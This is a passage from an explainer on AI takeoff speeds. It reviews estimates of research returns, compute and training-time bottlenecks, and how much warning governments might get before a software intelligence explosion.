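With r above 1, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is physically impossible. Growth would have to slow eventually, but a great many doublings could happen first.

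This allows a fast takeoff on the accumulation view. If every improvement raises efficiency by 5%, a doubling takes about 14 of them. In the last row of the table, AI makes the final 14 improvements in eight days, or about one every 14 hours, without any single large discovery. AI Impacts similarly argues that feedback loops aren't strictly discontinuities but could look much like them to the people living through them.

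### Estimates of r, and what could slow the loop

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares a new estimate with earlier ones:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
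| Tadepalli, mainly from the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Tadepalli's figure is the ratio of two growth rates. The efficiency of AI systems has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first rate is 1.07 times the second.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half after full automation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that automating AI research would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and gives about a 60% chance that progress would then keep accelerating.

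The evidence is weak. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill blame the experts' disagreement on flawed data and models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews an earlier study of r and concludes that accelerating growth is plausible but not established. r may also be lower than these figures, because they come from years when compute was growing quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the efficiency gain in language models appears only at larger scale, and that part of the gain might not continue on a fixed number of chips.

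Tadepalli also shows that an r above 1 isn't enough for an explosion while people still do some of the research. If AI gets more efficient but can't take on new kinds of tasks, the work left to people limits overall progress. If it takes on new tasks without getting more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work. An explosion requires fast enough progress on both, and Tadepalli finds that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Explosions occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which drew the uncertain inputs at random, but Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion.

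The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. A million AI researchers can choose experiments more carefully, but they can't run more than their chips allow. Whitfill and Wu argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that an explosion is possible only if extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. Their baseline estimate suggests it can. But according to Chan and colleagues, the same limited data imply that no explosion is possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

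Nobody knows whether they do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a more optimistic view of the loop, because better algorithms have also made experiments more efficient. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of performance. But this helps much less if researchers need ever more powerful models to learn anything new.

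Some of the largest training runs also currently take three months or more. A company that needed a run of that length for every new generation could produce at most four generations a year. It might move faster by improving an existing model after its main training, or by training more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either would help.

### How much warning there would be

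If Byrnes is right, there may be almost no warning. The new method would look like one more obscure research project until two years or less before superintelligence. Its progress would not show up in LLM test scores, and governments that monitored large data centres could miss it, since Byrnes expects about ten chips to be enough for training. Even if a small experiment produced an unusually efficient learner, few people outside the field would notice. People would therefore have to prepare before they had clear evidence of danger.

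In Greenblatt's version of the single-discovery view, people would first see weaker forms of the new method. That could give them months or years to study it, although earlier trends would still be a poor guide to how fast it would improve.

Gradual accumulation gives the most warning. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes ways to use that warning, such as testing AI systems slightly below human level and getting governments involved. People wouldn't have to get everything right in advance, but so many companies and countries would be taking part that nobody would control the outcome.

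A feedback loop would shorten the time left to act on that warning. With r at 2 in the example above, the first five doublings take 17 months and the next five take three. A government that waited until after the fifth doubling to act would have three months left, compared with 14 months if r were 1.2 and 30 months if r were 1.

The first signs would appear inside AI companies, because they use new systems before releasing them. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast efficiency is improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. The efficiency figure would be especially useful. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.
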